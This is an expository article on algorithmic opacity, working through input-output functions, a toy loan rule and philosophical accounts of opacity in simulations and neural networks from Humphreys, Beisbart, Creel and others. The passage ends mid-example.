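# Algorithmic Opacity: When an Algorithm's Input-Output Function Cannot Be Known or Reconstructed

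## What is an algorithm's input-output function, and what is it to know it?

An algorithm is a definite procedure that takes inputs and produces outputs. Long division is one, and so is the routine a bank's computer uses to approve or reject an application. People call an algorithm opaque when they cannot know or understand it in some respect that matters to them, and philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about which respect that is. One answer is the algorithm's input-output function, the pairing of every admissible input with its output. On this view, an algorithm is opaque to a person who cannot know that pairing and cannot reconstruct it from what they have. This definition is complicated, mostly because "knowing a function" can mean several things.

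### Algorithms, programs and functions

No definition of "algorithm" is generally accepted, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, but the classical proposals overlap a good deal. The logician Stephen Kleene required an algorithm to be a finite set of instructions that a machine can follow without insight and that halts with an answer after finitely many steps. The computer scientist Donald Knuth added that each step must be precise, and basic enough for a person to carry out with pencil and paper. A program expresses an algorithm in a particular programming language, so one algorithm can have many programs.

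A function in the mathematician's sense contains no steps at all. If *X* is the set of admissible inputs, the function *f* is the set of pairs (*x*, *f*(*x*)), one pair for each *x* in *X*. Time, memory and order of operations don't come into it. (An algorithm that flips coins still fits, provided the results of the flips count among its inputs.)

Addition shows how far the two can come apart. MIT's *Problem Set 4* (2006), for a programming course, gives students two procedures that add whole numbers *a* and *b* using nothing except "increase by 1" and "decrease by 1":

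- slow-add1: if *a* is 0, the answer is *b*. Otherwise, use slow-add1 to add *a* − 1 and *b*, then increase the result by 1.
- slow-add2: if *a* is 0, the answer is *b*. Otherwise, start again with *a* − 1 and *b* + 1.

Given 4 and 5, slow-add1 postpones four increases, gets down to the bare 5, and then works back up through 6, 7 and 8 to 9. Slow-add2 postpones nothing. It passes through the pairs (4, 5), (3, 6), (2, 7), (1, 8) and (0, 9) and stops. A short argument covers all the other cases. Each step of slow-add2 takes 1 from *a* and gives 1 to *b*, so the total never changes, and when *a* reaches 0 the whole total sits in *b*. In slow-add1 exactly *a* postponed increases pile up on top of *b*. Both procedures therefore end at *a* + *b* for every *a* from zero upwards. (For a negative *a* neither ever stops, which is why the definition of the function needs the word "admissible".)

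Philosophers of computing distinguish a system's extension, which is what it computes, from its intension, which is how it computes it. *Intensional Differences Between Programming Languages* (2025) traces the distinction to Gottlob Frege's example of the morning star and the evening star, two descriptions of the planet Venus. Slow-add1 and slow-add2 are likewise two descriptions of addition. Someone who sees only the sums, and not how long they take, cannot tell which one is running.

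A person can also know a function without having a procedure for computing it. The square root of *x* is the non-negative number whose square is *x*. This definition fixes every input-output pair and lets a person check a proposed answer. But as Source Academy points out in its online edition of the textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, the definition gives almost no help in finding the square root of a given number.

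### A loan rule in eight rows

Suppose a bank uses an algorithm to decide small loans based on three yes/no questions: whether the applicant has a steady job, has high debt, and has defaulted on a loan before. There are only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of answers, so the algorithm's input-output function can be written as a table with eight rows.

| Steady job | High debt | Past default | Decision |
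|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | yes | yes | refuse |
| no | no | no | refuse |
| no | no | yes | refuse |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | refuse |

There are at least four things a person might know here:

- The output for one input. An applicant with a steady job, low debt and a past default gets a letter of approval, and so knows one row.
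- The whole table. A clerk with the eight rows on a card can look up anybody.
- A short rule that generates the table: approve anyone with a steady job, unless they have both high debt and a past default.
- The reasons for the rule. Maybe the bank found that people with wages recover from one kind of money trouble but not from two together. Maybe a manager copied the rule from a competitor.

The clerk could use the card for years without noticing the rule, but anyone with the rule can write out the table in a minute. The difference between having the table and having the rule hardly matters with eight rows. With thirty yes/no questions, the table has 2³⁰ rows, a little over a billion, and a person can hold the whole function in mind only by knowing a short rule. Some tables have no short rule. If the bank had tossed a coin for each row, the table might well be the best description anyone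 could give.

The reasons for computing a function lie outside the algorithm. The vision scientist David Marr made this point with a cash register. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a page of course notes, sets out his scheme, with a theory of addition at the top, then column addition with carrying as one algorithm for it, then wires and transistors. The theory of addition includes rules about zero and order that are useful in a shop: buying nothing should cost nothing, and the bill should not depend on the order of the items. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) read Marr as wanting both to specify the function and to explain why the system needs to compute it, which means looking at the environment and the task. *Marr on Computational-Level Theories* (2022) calls these two elements the "what" and the "why". In the loan case, someone could study the table and the code indefinitely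 without learning whether the rule tracks repayment.

The question "Why was I refused?" is ambiguous in this way. Suppose an applicant has a steady job, high debt and a past default. If she wants to know which of her answers made the difference, the table is enough, because it shows that a "no" on either debt or default would have got her the loan. If she wants to know why the bank treats that combination as disqualifying, she needs the bank's reasons.

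### Access to the box and access to the code

A query is one trial in which an observer chooses an input and sees the output. Someone who can make queries but cannot see the code has black-box access. The Tow Center's *Reverse Engineering*, which recommends such methods to journalists, describes the box as having two little openings, the input and the output. Someone who can read the code has white-box access. Eight queries are enough to fill in the loan algorithm's whole table without the code. Real applicants usually have much less than black-box access, since each sees one row and did not choose it.

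Common descriptions of a black box focus on how or why an algorithm turns inputs into outputs. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, quoted in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026), wrote that we can observe the inputs and outputs but "we cannot tell how one becomes the other". *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes the unknown as why the model produces the outputs it does. Both descriptions treat the inputs and outputs as visible, but in practice an observer sees only some of them, and knowing the function requires knowing them all. After eight queries, an observer knows the loan algorithm's full function, even though the algorithm is still a black box in Pasquale's sense. An observer who has made only three queries doesn't know the function either.

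Much of the recent literature concerns neural networks. A neural network consists of many simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes on an output that depends on the total. One unit is enough for the loan rule. Count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and approve when

2 × job − debt − default ≥ 1.

The weights here are 2, −1 and −1. Changing the last weight to −2 produces a different function, in which the unit refuses everyone with a past default, but doubling all three weights and the threshold leaves the function the same. In practice, engineers use a training procedure rather than setting the weights by hand. The procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights on small batches of examples to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) describes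 a deep neural network (one with many layers of units) as, at a basic level, a device for approximating functions. Modern networks have millions or billions of weights, and Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, notes that even deciding whether two of them have learned the same function can be hard. This is partly because reordering the units in a layer can leave the function unchanged, and just ten units have more than 3.5 million possible orderings.

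### Unavailable and unreconstructable

An algorithm is opaque to a person at a given time if they do not know its input-output function and cannot work it out from the observations, code or records they have. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) also treats opacity as a property of the relation between a person and a system. On that view, the loan algorithm can be opaque to the applicant but transparent to the programmer.

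Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2022) give a similar account in *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*. They divide an algorithm into input, procedure and output, and call it opaque to an agent who lacks an epistemic justification for at least one of the three. Suppose the clerk with the card is convinced that the fourth row is a mistake. Kubyshkina and Petrolo would count the algorithm as opaque to her, because its output conflicts with what she believes. On the function account, it isn't opaque to her, because she knows what it does with every applicant, including the ones she thinks it gets wrong.

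An algorithm's input-output function can be unknown for two reasons. The first is that information about it is unavailable because somebody withheld it, lost it or never recorded it. Withholding is the familiar case. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) calls it deliberate opacity and says the usual excuses are trade secrecy and the fear that people such as loan applicants and job candidates will "game the system". Records can also be missing for more mundane reasons. *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, by Facchini and Termine, mentions systems that train in an open environment such as the web, where it is practically impossible to establish afterwards which data influenced the training.

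In the second case, the function is unreconstructable, meaning that the person has observations, code or records but cannot work out the function from them. Suppose the bank has closed, its code is gone, and a former clerk has a log of past decisions that covers only six of the eight kinds of applicant. Four different functions fit the log, and nothing in it favours one over the others, however long she studies it.

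In her case the function is unreconstructable *because* information is unavailable, and this is probably the usual connection. But a bank that keeps its code secret and answers any query withholds information while leaving its function open to reconstruction. The remedies also differ. Chesterman (2020), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, distinguishes opacity that protects proprietary interests, which a court can cure by ordering disclosure, from the natural opacity of some systems, which such an order would not cure. The second half of the account adds much to the first only if a person can have all the relevant information and still be unable to work out the function.

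### What the holder of the code might still not know

Anyone who has an algorithm's code can compute its output for any input they choose, which is an obvious reason to doubt that its input-output function could be unknowable. If being able to do this counts as knowing the function, then no algorithm is opaque to its own programmers, and a neural network stops being opaque once its developer publishes the weights.

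Many people would find that result odd. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* describes physicists at the Large Hadron Collider who were considering deep learning algorithms to decide which particle collisions to save and which to discard. The physicists could run such an algorithm on any collision they liked, but they could not reconstruct why it saved some and discarded others. A sceptic can reply that the physicists don't know the reasons for these decisions, but they know the function itself as well as anyone could ask.

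In this reply, the sceptic treats two abilities as one. Someone who has the code can find out the decision for any one applicant, but it does not follow that she can find out what is true of all the decisions. Suppose the bank's form grows to sixty yes/no questions, so that the table has 2⁶⁰ rows, about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. A computer that ran a billion rows a second would need more than thirty-six years to get through them. If somebody asked whether the algorithm ever refuses a person with a steady job and low debt, one such refusal would settle the question, but approvals would settle it only if they covered every relevant row.

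Even when the table is large, a reader can know the function if she can work out general facts about the code's behaviour from its text. Code that approves everyone with a steady job and ignores the other fifty-nine answers has just as many rows, yet she knows them all at a glance. Source Academy's *Procedures Functions and the Processes They Generate* compares the beginning programmer to someone who has learned how the chess pieces move but cannot yet foresee the consequences of a move. A student could likewise run the two adding procedures all afternoon without knowing that they compute the same function, then see it immediately from the argument about the constant total.

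A sceptic can still say that the student knew the function all along and was ignorant only of some facts about it, just as everyone who can add knows addition though nobody knows every truth about it. If knowing a function required knowing all the general facts about it, even addition would be opaque. But if it were enough to be able to work out single outputs, nothing would be opaque to anyone with the code and enough computing time. The standard must lie somewhere between the two, and it may have to vary with what the person needs the function for. An applicant needs only one row of the table, but a regulator who must certify that the sixty-question algorithm never refuses anyone with a steady job and low debt needs a fact about a quarter of the table. She can get that fact from the code only if she can read it off or prove it.

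## What does it mean for an algorithm to resist knowledge and understanding?

The philosophers who first set out to define opacity were interested in computer simulations. They worried about what happens between the input and the output, and said little about input-output functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) defines a simulation, in the narrowest sense, as a program that approximates a mathematical model's behavior step by step. A climate model, for instance, takes the state of the air and the oceans at one date and computes their state at a later date. Like the loan algorithm, it computes a function, but it goes through far more steps than anyone could follow.

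### Humphreys on unknown elements

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, traces the debate to the philosopher Paul Humphreys. In 2004 Humphreys called the relationship between the initial and final states of many simulations opaque, because most of the steps between them are "not open to direct inspection and verification". In 2009 he gave two general definitions, in which "epistemic" means having to do with knowledge:

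- A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at a time t exactly when it has at least one "epistemically relevant" element that X doesn't know at t.
- The opacity is *essential* exactly when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements.

The bank's loan algorithm could be epistemically opaque to an applicant at first and become transparent to her later, if she gets the code and reads it. But Humphreys thought that large simulations are essentially opaque to all of us, because no human being can examine and justify every element of such a computation.

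He compared this with a mathematical proof. Durán explains in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* that a mathematician can decide which steps of a proof matter to the theorem and which are too trivial to keep, and then go through the steps that matter. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, finds a similar standard for computations in Humphreys's 2004 work. A process is transparent to someone who can break it into modular steps and find each of them acceptable, both alone and together with the others.

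Humphreys argued that the need for speed is the root cause of a computation's opacity, because the computation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step. But it would have to run very slowly. A person checking one step per second would need almost thirty-two years to check what a processor running a billion steps per second does in one second.

Beisbart objects that the definition doesn't make clear what it means to "know" an element or what counts as one. Knowing an element could mean knowing that it exists, what it contributes, what went into it and came out of it, or whether it is correct. A person could easily know some of these things without the rest. The number of elements also depends on how finely we divide the computation. For example, HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office, advances in half-hour steps. A run from 1990 to 2100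 is a single computation on the coarsest description, 110 if we count by years, nearly two million if we count by half-hours, and vastly more if we count additions and multiplications.

This leads to a dilemma. Coarse elements are clearly relevant, but there are few of them and a scientist can read their results off the output. A simulation made up of them therefore isn't opaque to her. Nobody could know all the fine elements, but it's doubtful that every one of them, down to each addition, is relevant. Humphreys himself granted that leaving out detail can improve understanding, and scientists use many instruments without knowing much about how they work.

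Letting each person's interests determine what is relevant doesn't help. The climate model would then be perfectly transparent to someone who didn't care about it, because there would be no relevant elements for her to know.

### Durán and Formanek on steps that nobody can survey

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, had already rewritten Humphreys's definition in a way that avoids the dilemma. They reason that a process can have *epistemically* relevant elements only if it justifies something. On this view, a simulation resembles an argument whose premises are the model's assumptions and the initial conditions, and whose conclusion describes a later state. The relevant elements are the steps of this argument. Beisbart adds that the conclusion concerns only what happens in the model, and that whether the model resembles the Earth is a separate matter.

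Durán and Formanek call a process opaque to a person at a time if she "doesn't have access to and can't survey" all the steps of the justification. She may lack access because the computer produces and discards the steps too quickly, or because there are too many for her to remember. She may also have every step in front of her but be unable to survey them, meaning that she can't check them all. Durán and Formanek evidently mean that either failure is enough, since they expect that most people with full access would still be unable to do the checking.

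The idea of surveyability comes from the philosophy of mathematics. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. For part of the proof, they used a computer to show that more than a thousand configurations each had a property called reducibility. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the proof was not surveyable, because mathematicians could not check it by hand. Paul Teller replied that Appel and Haken *had* surveyed the configurations, with a computer's help. If Teller's reasoning also applies to simulations, a scientist with a good enough checking program might face no opacity of this kind.

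Durán and Formanek count a justification as surveyable if it is finite in length and a person can check it in finite time. Taken literally, this rules out very little, because Appel and Haken's proof is finite, and so is every computation that stops. The definition is restrictive only because they add that the length and checking time a person can cope with depend on the person.

The number of steps also depends on what a person already knows. In one example, someone who knows a computer's circuits thoroughly writes a program in machine code that only prints "hello world". Its execution isn't opaque to her, because she can justify each step. She may treat everything that happens inside a half-adder, a small circuit that adds two binary digits, as one step because she already knows how it works.

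If slow-add2, the procedure that repeatedly subtracts 1 from *a* and adds 1 to *b*, starts with *a* equal to a trillion, a person checking one step per second would need more than 31,000 years. Yet anyone who has seen that the total of *a* and *b* never changes can justify the answer in two sentences, and she seems as entitled to treat the whole loop as one step as the programmer was with her half-adder. Whether the justification can be surveyed therefore depends on whether it is the run, which is too long for anyone to check, or the argument about the total, which anyone can follow. Durán and Formanek begin with a similar case. Mathematicians cannot go through all the natural numbers, but they know that every composite number has a prime factorisation because methods such as induction let them prove things about infinitely many numbers at once.

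Someone can therefore know an algorithm's function completely without being able to survey its run. Surveying a run also doesn't guarantee knowledge of the whole function. A person who surveys the loan algorithm's run for one applicant has justified only one row of the table and may know nothing about the other seven.

The word "impossible" in the definition of essential opacity needs clarifying. It can't mean logically impossible, because the idea of a human checking a trillion steps involves no contradiction. A stricter sense would require either a theory of human nature, which philosophers have disputed since Aristotle, or a choice of physical theory. Durán and Formanek settle for the common-sense view that humans act in finite time and space, with finite minds. Humphreys seems to have meant much the same, since he later wrote that people can no more have unlimited memory and speed, even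 in principle, than they can see atoms. Greif also takes "essential" to refer to limits that real people cannot realistically overcome. By this standard, most computational processes in science are essentially opaque to humans, although Durán and Formanek argue that people can still be justified in believing the results of a reliable process.

### Susan, who has checked everything

Beisbart accepts that surveyability removes the unclarity in Humphreys's definition, because nobody can check the whole of a large simulation by hand, however finely it is divided. But he thinks the new definition is too narrow. If opacity is only the impossibility of verification by hand, the definition captures only what computational scientists have long known. They usually carry out *verification*, the task of showing that a program solves its equations correctly, by testing the program on problems whose solutions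 they already know.

He also thinks the definition of opacity shouldn't include one particular cause of the difficulty. To support this, he imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows all the relevant details of the computations in a simulation and has checked every one. Suppose that a variable *v* is larger than 1 at some step because it was larger than 0.8 one step earlier, while two other variables were each larger than 0.1. According to Beisbart, Susan may know all these values and still not grasp that the earlier ones are *why* the later one is larger than 1. She also may not be able to say what would have happened if one of the computations had gone wrong in a particular way. For that she would need to calculate the alternative, or know the model well enough to anticipate it. He concludes that she lacks understanding, which requires grasping connections and being able to reason about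 slightly different situations.

The point about the connections is open to doubt. To check that *v* is correct at a given step, Susan has to see that it follows from the earlier values, which already looks like grasping a connection. But she could do this a trillion times without any idea why the simulation ended up where it did, because nobody can hold a trillion small connections in mind as one reason.

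The point about alternatives is much harder to dispute. Susan has checked only a single run, so she has one input, one output and a complete record of the steps between them. She fully meets the surveyability standard but still knows only one input-output pair of the function. If someone changed the input slightly, she would have to start again.

Beisbart gets a similar result from the Game of Life, a simulation that the mathematician John Conway devised. It takes place on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules are easy to learn, but it is very difficult to understand how the patterns they produce arise. The example counts against a definition that Humphreys and the philosopher Ramón Alvarado published in 2017, under which a representation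 is opaque if its states, or the rules for moving between them, are closed to human scrutiny and understanding. Anyone can examine and understand the states and rules of the Game of Life.

Beisbart thinks that a definition of opacity should start from the word's ordinary meaning. A defender of the older definitions could reply that philosophers may use a technical term however they like, but he answers that people who use the word "opacity" tend to slide back to its ordinary meaning. Cyrille Imbert, for instance, lists Humphreys's notion as one kind of opacity, but he also lists a kind that has nothing to do with the number of steps, which arises when experts from several fields build a simulation together and expertise in one field isn't enough to understand the whole.

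### Why did the model's sea rise by 0.44 metres?

In ordinary language, something is opaque if it is hard to see through or understand. Beisbart accordingly takes opacity to be a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. A disposition is a tendency that a thing has even when nothing triggers it. For example, a glass is fragile even while it sits safely on a shelf.

The function account requires that a person be unable to work out the function from what she has. This is a middle course between two simpler definitions he considers. The first defines opacity as a mere lack of knowledge or understanding, but people are ignorant of many things only because they never looked. A clerk who has left the card with the eight rows in a drawer doesn't know the loan function, but this shows nothing about the algorithm, and the function account doesn't count her case as opacity. The second defines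 opacity as the impossibility of knowing or understanding, which would mean that nobody could ever overcome it. The function account allows that new records or a clever proof could end the opacity.

What exactly has to be hard to know? Scientists run a simulation in order to obtain an outcome, so Beisbart thinks the natural question is why that outcome arose. His example is a finding with HadCM3 from 2000, that global-average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. The number 0.44 is the simulation's *output*. That the sea rises by 0.44 metres *in the model* is the *outcome*. If scientists conclude that the real sea will rise by about that much, this is their *result*. The question concerns the outcome, and he distinguishes explanations on three levels:

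- Physical: the laws of electric circuits lead from the initial state of the hardware to its final state.
- Computational: the calculations that the algorithm calls for lead from the initial numbers to the final ones.
- Representational: the model's equations for the atmosphere and the ocean lead from its initial climate to its climate in 2100.

Nobody could know the physical or the computational explanation in detail, but a scientist can know the representational one. This requires knowing the initial conditions, the model's equations, and that the program solves them closely enough, which verification can often establish. So on his view, knowing *why* the model produced 0.44 metres isn't especially difficult. It isn't very illuminating either, since it amounts to knowing that the sea rises by 0.44 metres because these equations imply it for this starting point.

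Understanding asks for more. The philosopher Alison Hills proposed in 2016 that someone understands why *p* is the case, where *q* is the explanation, if she has six abilities. She can:

- follow another person's explanation of *p*
- explain *p* in her own words
- infer *p* from *q*
- infer a variant of *p* from a variant of *q*
- supply *q* when she learns that *p*
- supply a variant of *q* when she learns of a variant of *p*

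Beisbart thinks that most of these come easily to someone who already knows the explanation, but that the two involving variants are extremely demanding. One requires working out how far the sea would have risen if the modellers had described clouds differently, and the other what change in the initial conditions, or in the treatment of clouds, would have brought the rise down to 0.32 metres. A scientist cannot solve the equations exactly, and there are far too many calculations to do by hand. Reasoning from the hardware would be even harder.

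Because understanding requires these abilities, a person who understands why the model produced 0.44 metres has to know its input-output function, at least near the actual input. Suppose that the variant of *q* differs from the original only in the initial conditions. Inferring the matching variant of *p* then means giving the output for a neighbouring input, and reasoning in the opposite direction means finding an input that gives a chosen output. If the variant changes the clouds instead, Beisbart's scientist has to know something about similar algorithms, because a model with different equations computes a different function. The function account doesn't require this knowledge. But she can understand this one outcome without knowing what the model would do with wildly different inputs, so she can remain ignorant of most of its function.

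### Running the model again

An obvious objection is that scientists can find out what would happen with different clouds by changing the program and running it again. Climate scientists often do this. In 2007, for example, Collins and colleagues varied several of the Hadley model's parameters to see how the outcomes changed.

Beisbart replies that running the model again takes a lot of computing time, and that opacity requires only that the inference be difficult. On one older processor, a low-resolution version of HadCM3 needed about four hours to simulate a month. At that rate, simulating the 110 years up to 2100 would take 220 days.

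This reply makes opacity depend on computing power, so a faster machine would make the same model less opaque without any change to its code. It also doesn't apply to algorithms that take little computation to run. In the sixty-question version of the loan algorithm, sixty other forms differ from an applicant's in just one answer, and a laptop could run them all in an instant. Someone with black-box access could therefore tell which answers mattered on their own in any particular case, but she still couldn't give the regulator a guarantee that covers every applicant.

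Another of Beisbart's observations seems stronger. After making their changes, Collins and colleagues wrote that their next task was to understand *why* the simulations showed only small differences in ocean heat uptake and global temperature. They already had the variants' outputs but didn't think they understood them yet.

Johannes Lenhard raises a different version of the objection. He holds that scientists can develop a feel for a model's behaviour by running it many times and visualising the outputs. Beisbart agrees that this helps. But it takes considerable resources, and the feel it gives is mostly qualitative. For example, a scientist may learn that raising some parameter increases rainfall, but not by how much. And a model can be opaque even if scientists have a way to overcome its opacity.

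One could try to rule out such objections by insisting that opacity is a relation between people and simulations, so people can't use the simulation itself to make it less opaque to them. Beisbart finds this plausible but leaves the question open, because some philosophers think the relevant knower may be a person together with her machines.

His final definition makes opacity a matter of degree. The application of a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists in the default setting find it difficult to know and to understand why the outcome arose. In the default setting, these scientists have built the simulation, know its variables and equations, and have just applied it for the first time. A method as a whole is opaque to the extent that its typical applications are, which excludes special cases such as highly symmetrical starting points for which scientists can solve the equations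 on paper. For a yes-or-no answer, one can call a method opaque when its opacity exceeds a threshold that suits the context.

### Does opacity belong to the algorithm or to the person?

Beisbart uses average scientists as the reference point, and so can discuss a method's opacity without naming a particular person. Humphreys's definitions always name an agent, but *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* (San Pedro, 2020) points out that the agent plays a different role in each. Ordinary opacity depends on what the agent happens to know, so the agent can overcome it by learning everything relevant, whereas essential opacity depends only on the agent's capacities.

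San Pedro argues that both definitions allow for degrees of opacity, even though they look like yes-or-no tests because one unknown element is enough to make a process opaque. A process may become less opaque to a scientist over time, or be less opaque to her than to a colleague, and two processes may be opaque to her to different degrees. Where opacity is essential, her capacities limit how far study can reduce it.

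San Pedro raises the question of how to measure these degrees but sets it aside. Counting unknown elements doesn't work, because a person who doesn't know one element in a million might be missing the one that decides the outcome. Counting unknown rows of the function has a similar problem, because reading one line of code can reveal more rows than a lifetime of queries.

San Pedro also holds that algorithms, equations and theorems are never opaque in themselves. Only particular processes, such as running a program on a machine, are opaque, and only relative to an agent. On the function account, opacity is also relative to a person, but it isn't limited to processes, because a function can be unknown even if nobody ever runs the algorithm that computes it. Greif distinguishes two senses in which opacity is relative to agents. Individuals differ in what they know and want to know, and all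 members of a population share certain limits on how much information they can process. Humphreys also considered non-human agents, including artificial ones that might have access to parts of science that are inaccessible to people. Beisbart considers only human beings.

Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that accounts of opacity focus too much on agents. Earlier authors attributed opacity to someone's lack of technical skill, a failure to follow good practice, or the nature of the agent. Alvarado argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from these limitations or change when they do, so they cannot explain it. He calls these cases agent-neutral and agent-independent.

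The former clerk's log, which covers only six of the eight kinds of applicant, seems to fit part of this description. Greater intelligence would not give her the two missing rows. But a colleague who also had those rows would know the whole function, so her situation still depends on which records she has. Opacity can therefore depend on people's circumstances without depending on their abilities, and an account that groups both under "the agent's limitations" will miss this.

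Could there be opacity that no agent whatever could overcome? Boge and Grünke (2019), in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, call this *fundamental* opacity. They put Humphreys's definitions into logical notation and then extend them. If *i* stands for a relevant piece of information about a process, the three notions come out roughly like this:

- Opaque to X at t: there is an *i* that X does not know at t.
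- Essentially opaque to X: for every time t, there is an *i* that X does not know at t.
- Fundamentally opaque: for every agent X and every time t, there is an *i* that X does not know at t.

The order of the words in the middle definition matters because the missing *i* can be a different one at different times. For example, about a million lines of code can be relevant to a full simulation for ATLAS, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider. A physicist could conceivably learn every line but forget the early ones by the time she reached the late ones, so that she never knew them all at once.

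Replacing "impossible" with "never" is more questionable. If a computer generates a short program, runs it once and deletes it before anybody looks, nobody ever knows the relevant facts about that run, although anybody could have learned them in a minute. Boge and Grünke's verbal explanation is better than the formula on this point because it concerns what an agent would be *able* to obtain.

Boge and Grünke use Laplace's demon as their test case. The demon is an imaginary intellect, described by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1814, for which nothing would be uncertain. An algorithm's rules fix every step, so a demon with enough calculating power could work through any simulation and any neural network's training. Boge and Grünke conclude that both are only contingently opaque, meaning that the opacity depends on what the agents are like. They trace the opacity of simulations to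 complexity, and that of machine learning partly to the training procedure, which goes through a huge number of steps without anyone directing them. They are not certain that fundamental opacity exists. Their best candidate comes from Bohmian versions of quantum theory, in which a particle has a precise velocity that no experiment could reveal.

The demon's abilities are limited. Boge and Grünke concede that carrying out an algorithm's steps would not immediately give it insight into how the algorithm works, so it is in much the same position as Susan. It could fill in the table for the sixty-question loan algorithm, because 2⁶⁰ rows is finite. But addition has infinitely many input-output pairs, and a demon that computed them one at a time, however fast, would never finish. It would have to find the argument about the constant total, as the student did. It also could not fill the gaps in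 the former clerk's log.

### One cause or several

These definitions may not all describe the same thing. In *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, Beisbart (2026) collects statements in which scientists and commentators call machine learning opaque. They report that people have difficulty with various tasks, such as predicting a model's outputs accurately. Beisbart then asks whether opacity in Humphreys's sense explains these difficulties. He finds that it applies to some forms of machine learning and is one cause of the difficulties. Another is that researchers currently lack informative higher-level descriptions of these models.

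He sees two ways to tidy up the terminology. "Opacity" can be an umbrella term for all the difficulties, or it can name one specific problem that does much to explain them.

The function account only makes sense as a proposal of the second kind, so it should be judged by how well it diagnoses the complaints about opacity. It does well with the complaint about prediction, since a person who doesn't know the function and can't work it out can't reliably predict the output. It can also make sense of the missing higher-level descriptions. Like the short rule for the bank's table, a good description of a neural network would give a person general facts about the outputs that she could never collect row by row. The account does less well with climate scientists who have the outputs for a whole set of variants and still ask why they differ so little. If "opacity" is an umbrella term, these scientists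 face one more kind of it. On the function account, they could know everything about the model's inputs and outputs and still not have an answer to their question.

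## What exactly is unknown: the function, the procedure or the reasons?

Two people can agree that a loan algorithm is opaque but not know different things about it. Writers on opacity also disagree about what is unknown. Columbia Journalism Review's *Algorithmic Accountability* recommends that reporters reverse engineer an algorithm's input-output relationships, so the reporters lack the function. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes opacity as the inability of users or developers to see how a system arrives at outputs from given inputs, which is a lack of knowledge about the procedure. Climate scientists who have all the outputs and still ask why the outputs differ so little are also missing something other than the function.

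### Creel on the algorithm, the code and the run

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets aside secrecy and lack of training. She considers only the opacity that troubles skilled people who build and use a system, and distinguishes three kinds of knowledge they might want:

- *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules by which it turns inputs into outputs.
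- *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
- *Run transparency* is knowing what happened when a particular machine ran the program on particular data.

Climate models often lack functional transparency. Modellers assemble them from smaller models of the oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation, then add kludges, local fixes with no theoretical motivation, to get the whole model working. These kludges may change the model's algorithm into one that nobody can state, even though the model may still look as if it follows a tidy one.

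Her example of missing structural transparency comes from the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project. Its scientists implemented the same mathematical model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and found coding errors when they compared the results. Until then, cosmologists had known which algorithm they wanted but not that the code departed from it.

Her example for run transparency is telescopes that hang from balloons and measure the radiation left over from the early universe. Cosmic rays can flip bits in their electronics and corrupt the data. Studying the algorithm and the code wouldn't reveal this problem, because it isn't in either of them.

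Creel argues that a person can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the others. She disagrees with Humphreys, who expected that breaking a computation into acceptable steps would also yield an understanding of the algorithm. A person with the weights of a small neural network could trace every unit's response to an image and predict the classification, but still not know how the learned algorithm classifies images correctly. On Creel's view, the network then lacks functional transparency.

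The word "functional" is misleading here, because Creel's functional transparency requires more than the function account does. Someone who knows that a program adds any two whole numbers knows its input-output function, but doesn't have functional transparency until she finds out whether it runs slow-add1 or slow-add2. On both accounts, though, knowing a single case isn't enough. Creel objects to definitions that count a model as transparent if a person can step through the calculation for one input, because a hopelessly complicated model might have one easy path that leads to an error message.

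The telescope example also shows that "the function" can be ambiguous. When a cosmic ray flips a bit, the algorithm still computes the same function, but the machine produces a different output. A person could therefore know the function perfectly and still mispredict the machine. The function account leaves out this kind of ignorance because it is a claim about algorithms. It handles the cosmology software better, because code with an integration error computes a different function from the intended one. The scientists discovered the difference by comparing outputs.

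### How a network learned and what it learned

In 2022, Boge proposed another distinction, specifically for deep neural networks. *How-opacity* concerns how training changes the network's function in response to data. *What-opacity* concerns what the network has learned, particularly which features of the data drive its predictions. Boge regards them as two dimensions of one problem because both concern the same learning process. He also considers them independent, citing research that reduces one without addressing the other.

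He illustrates how-opacity with a 2017 experiment by Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby. They measured how much information each layer of a network carried about the input and about the desired output during training. In the networks they tested, the layers first gained information about the output and later lost information about the input. (Other researchers have since found that this pattern depends heavily on the mathematical functions the units apply.) The training data were patterns of dots on a sphere, which could have stood for almost anything. The experiment therefore helps explain how such networks learn, but not which features of real data they rely on.

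For what-opacity, he cites a 2018 particle physics study in which Chang and colleagues tested a network that had to distinguish simulated traces of a hypothetical new particle from background events. They reweighted the data so that a chosen quantity, such as the particle's mass, no longer carried any information, and checked how much worse the network did.

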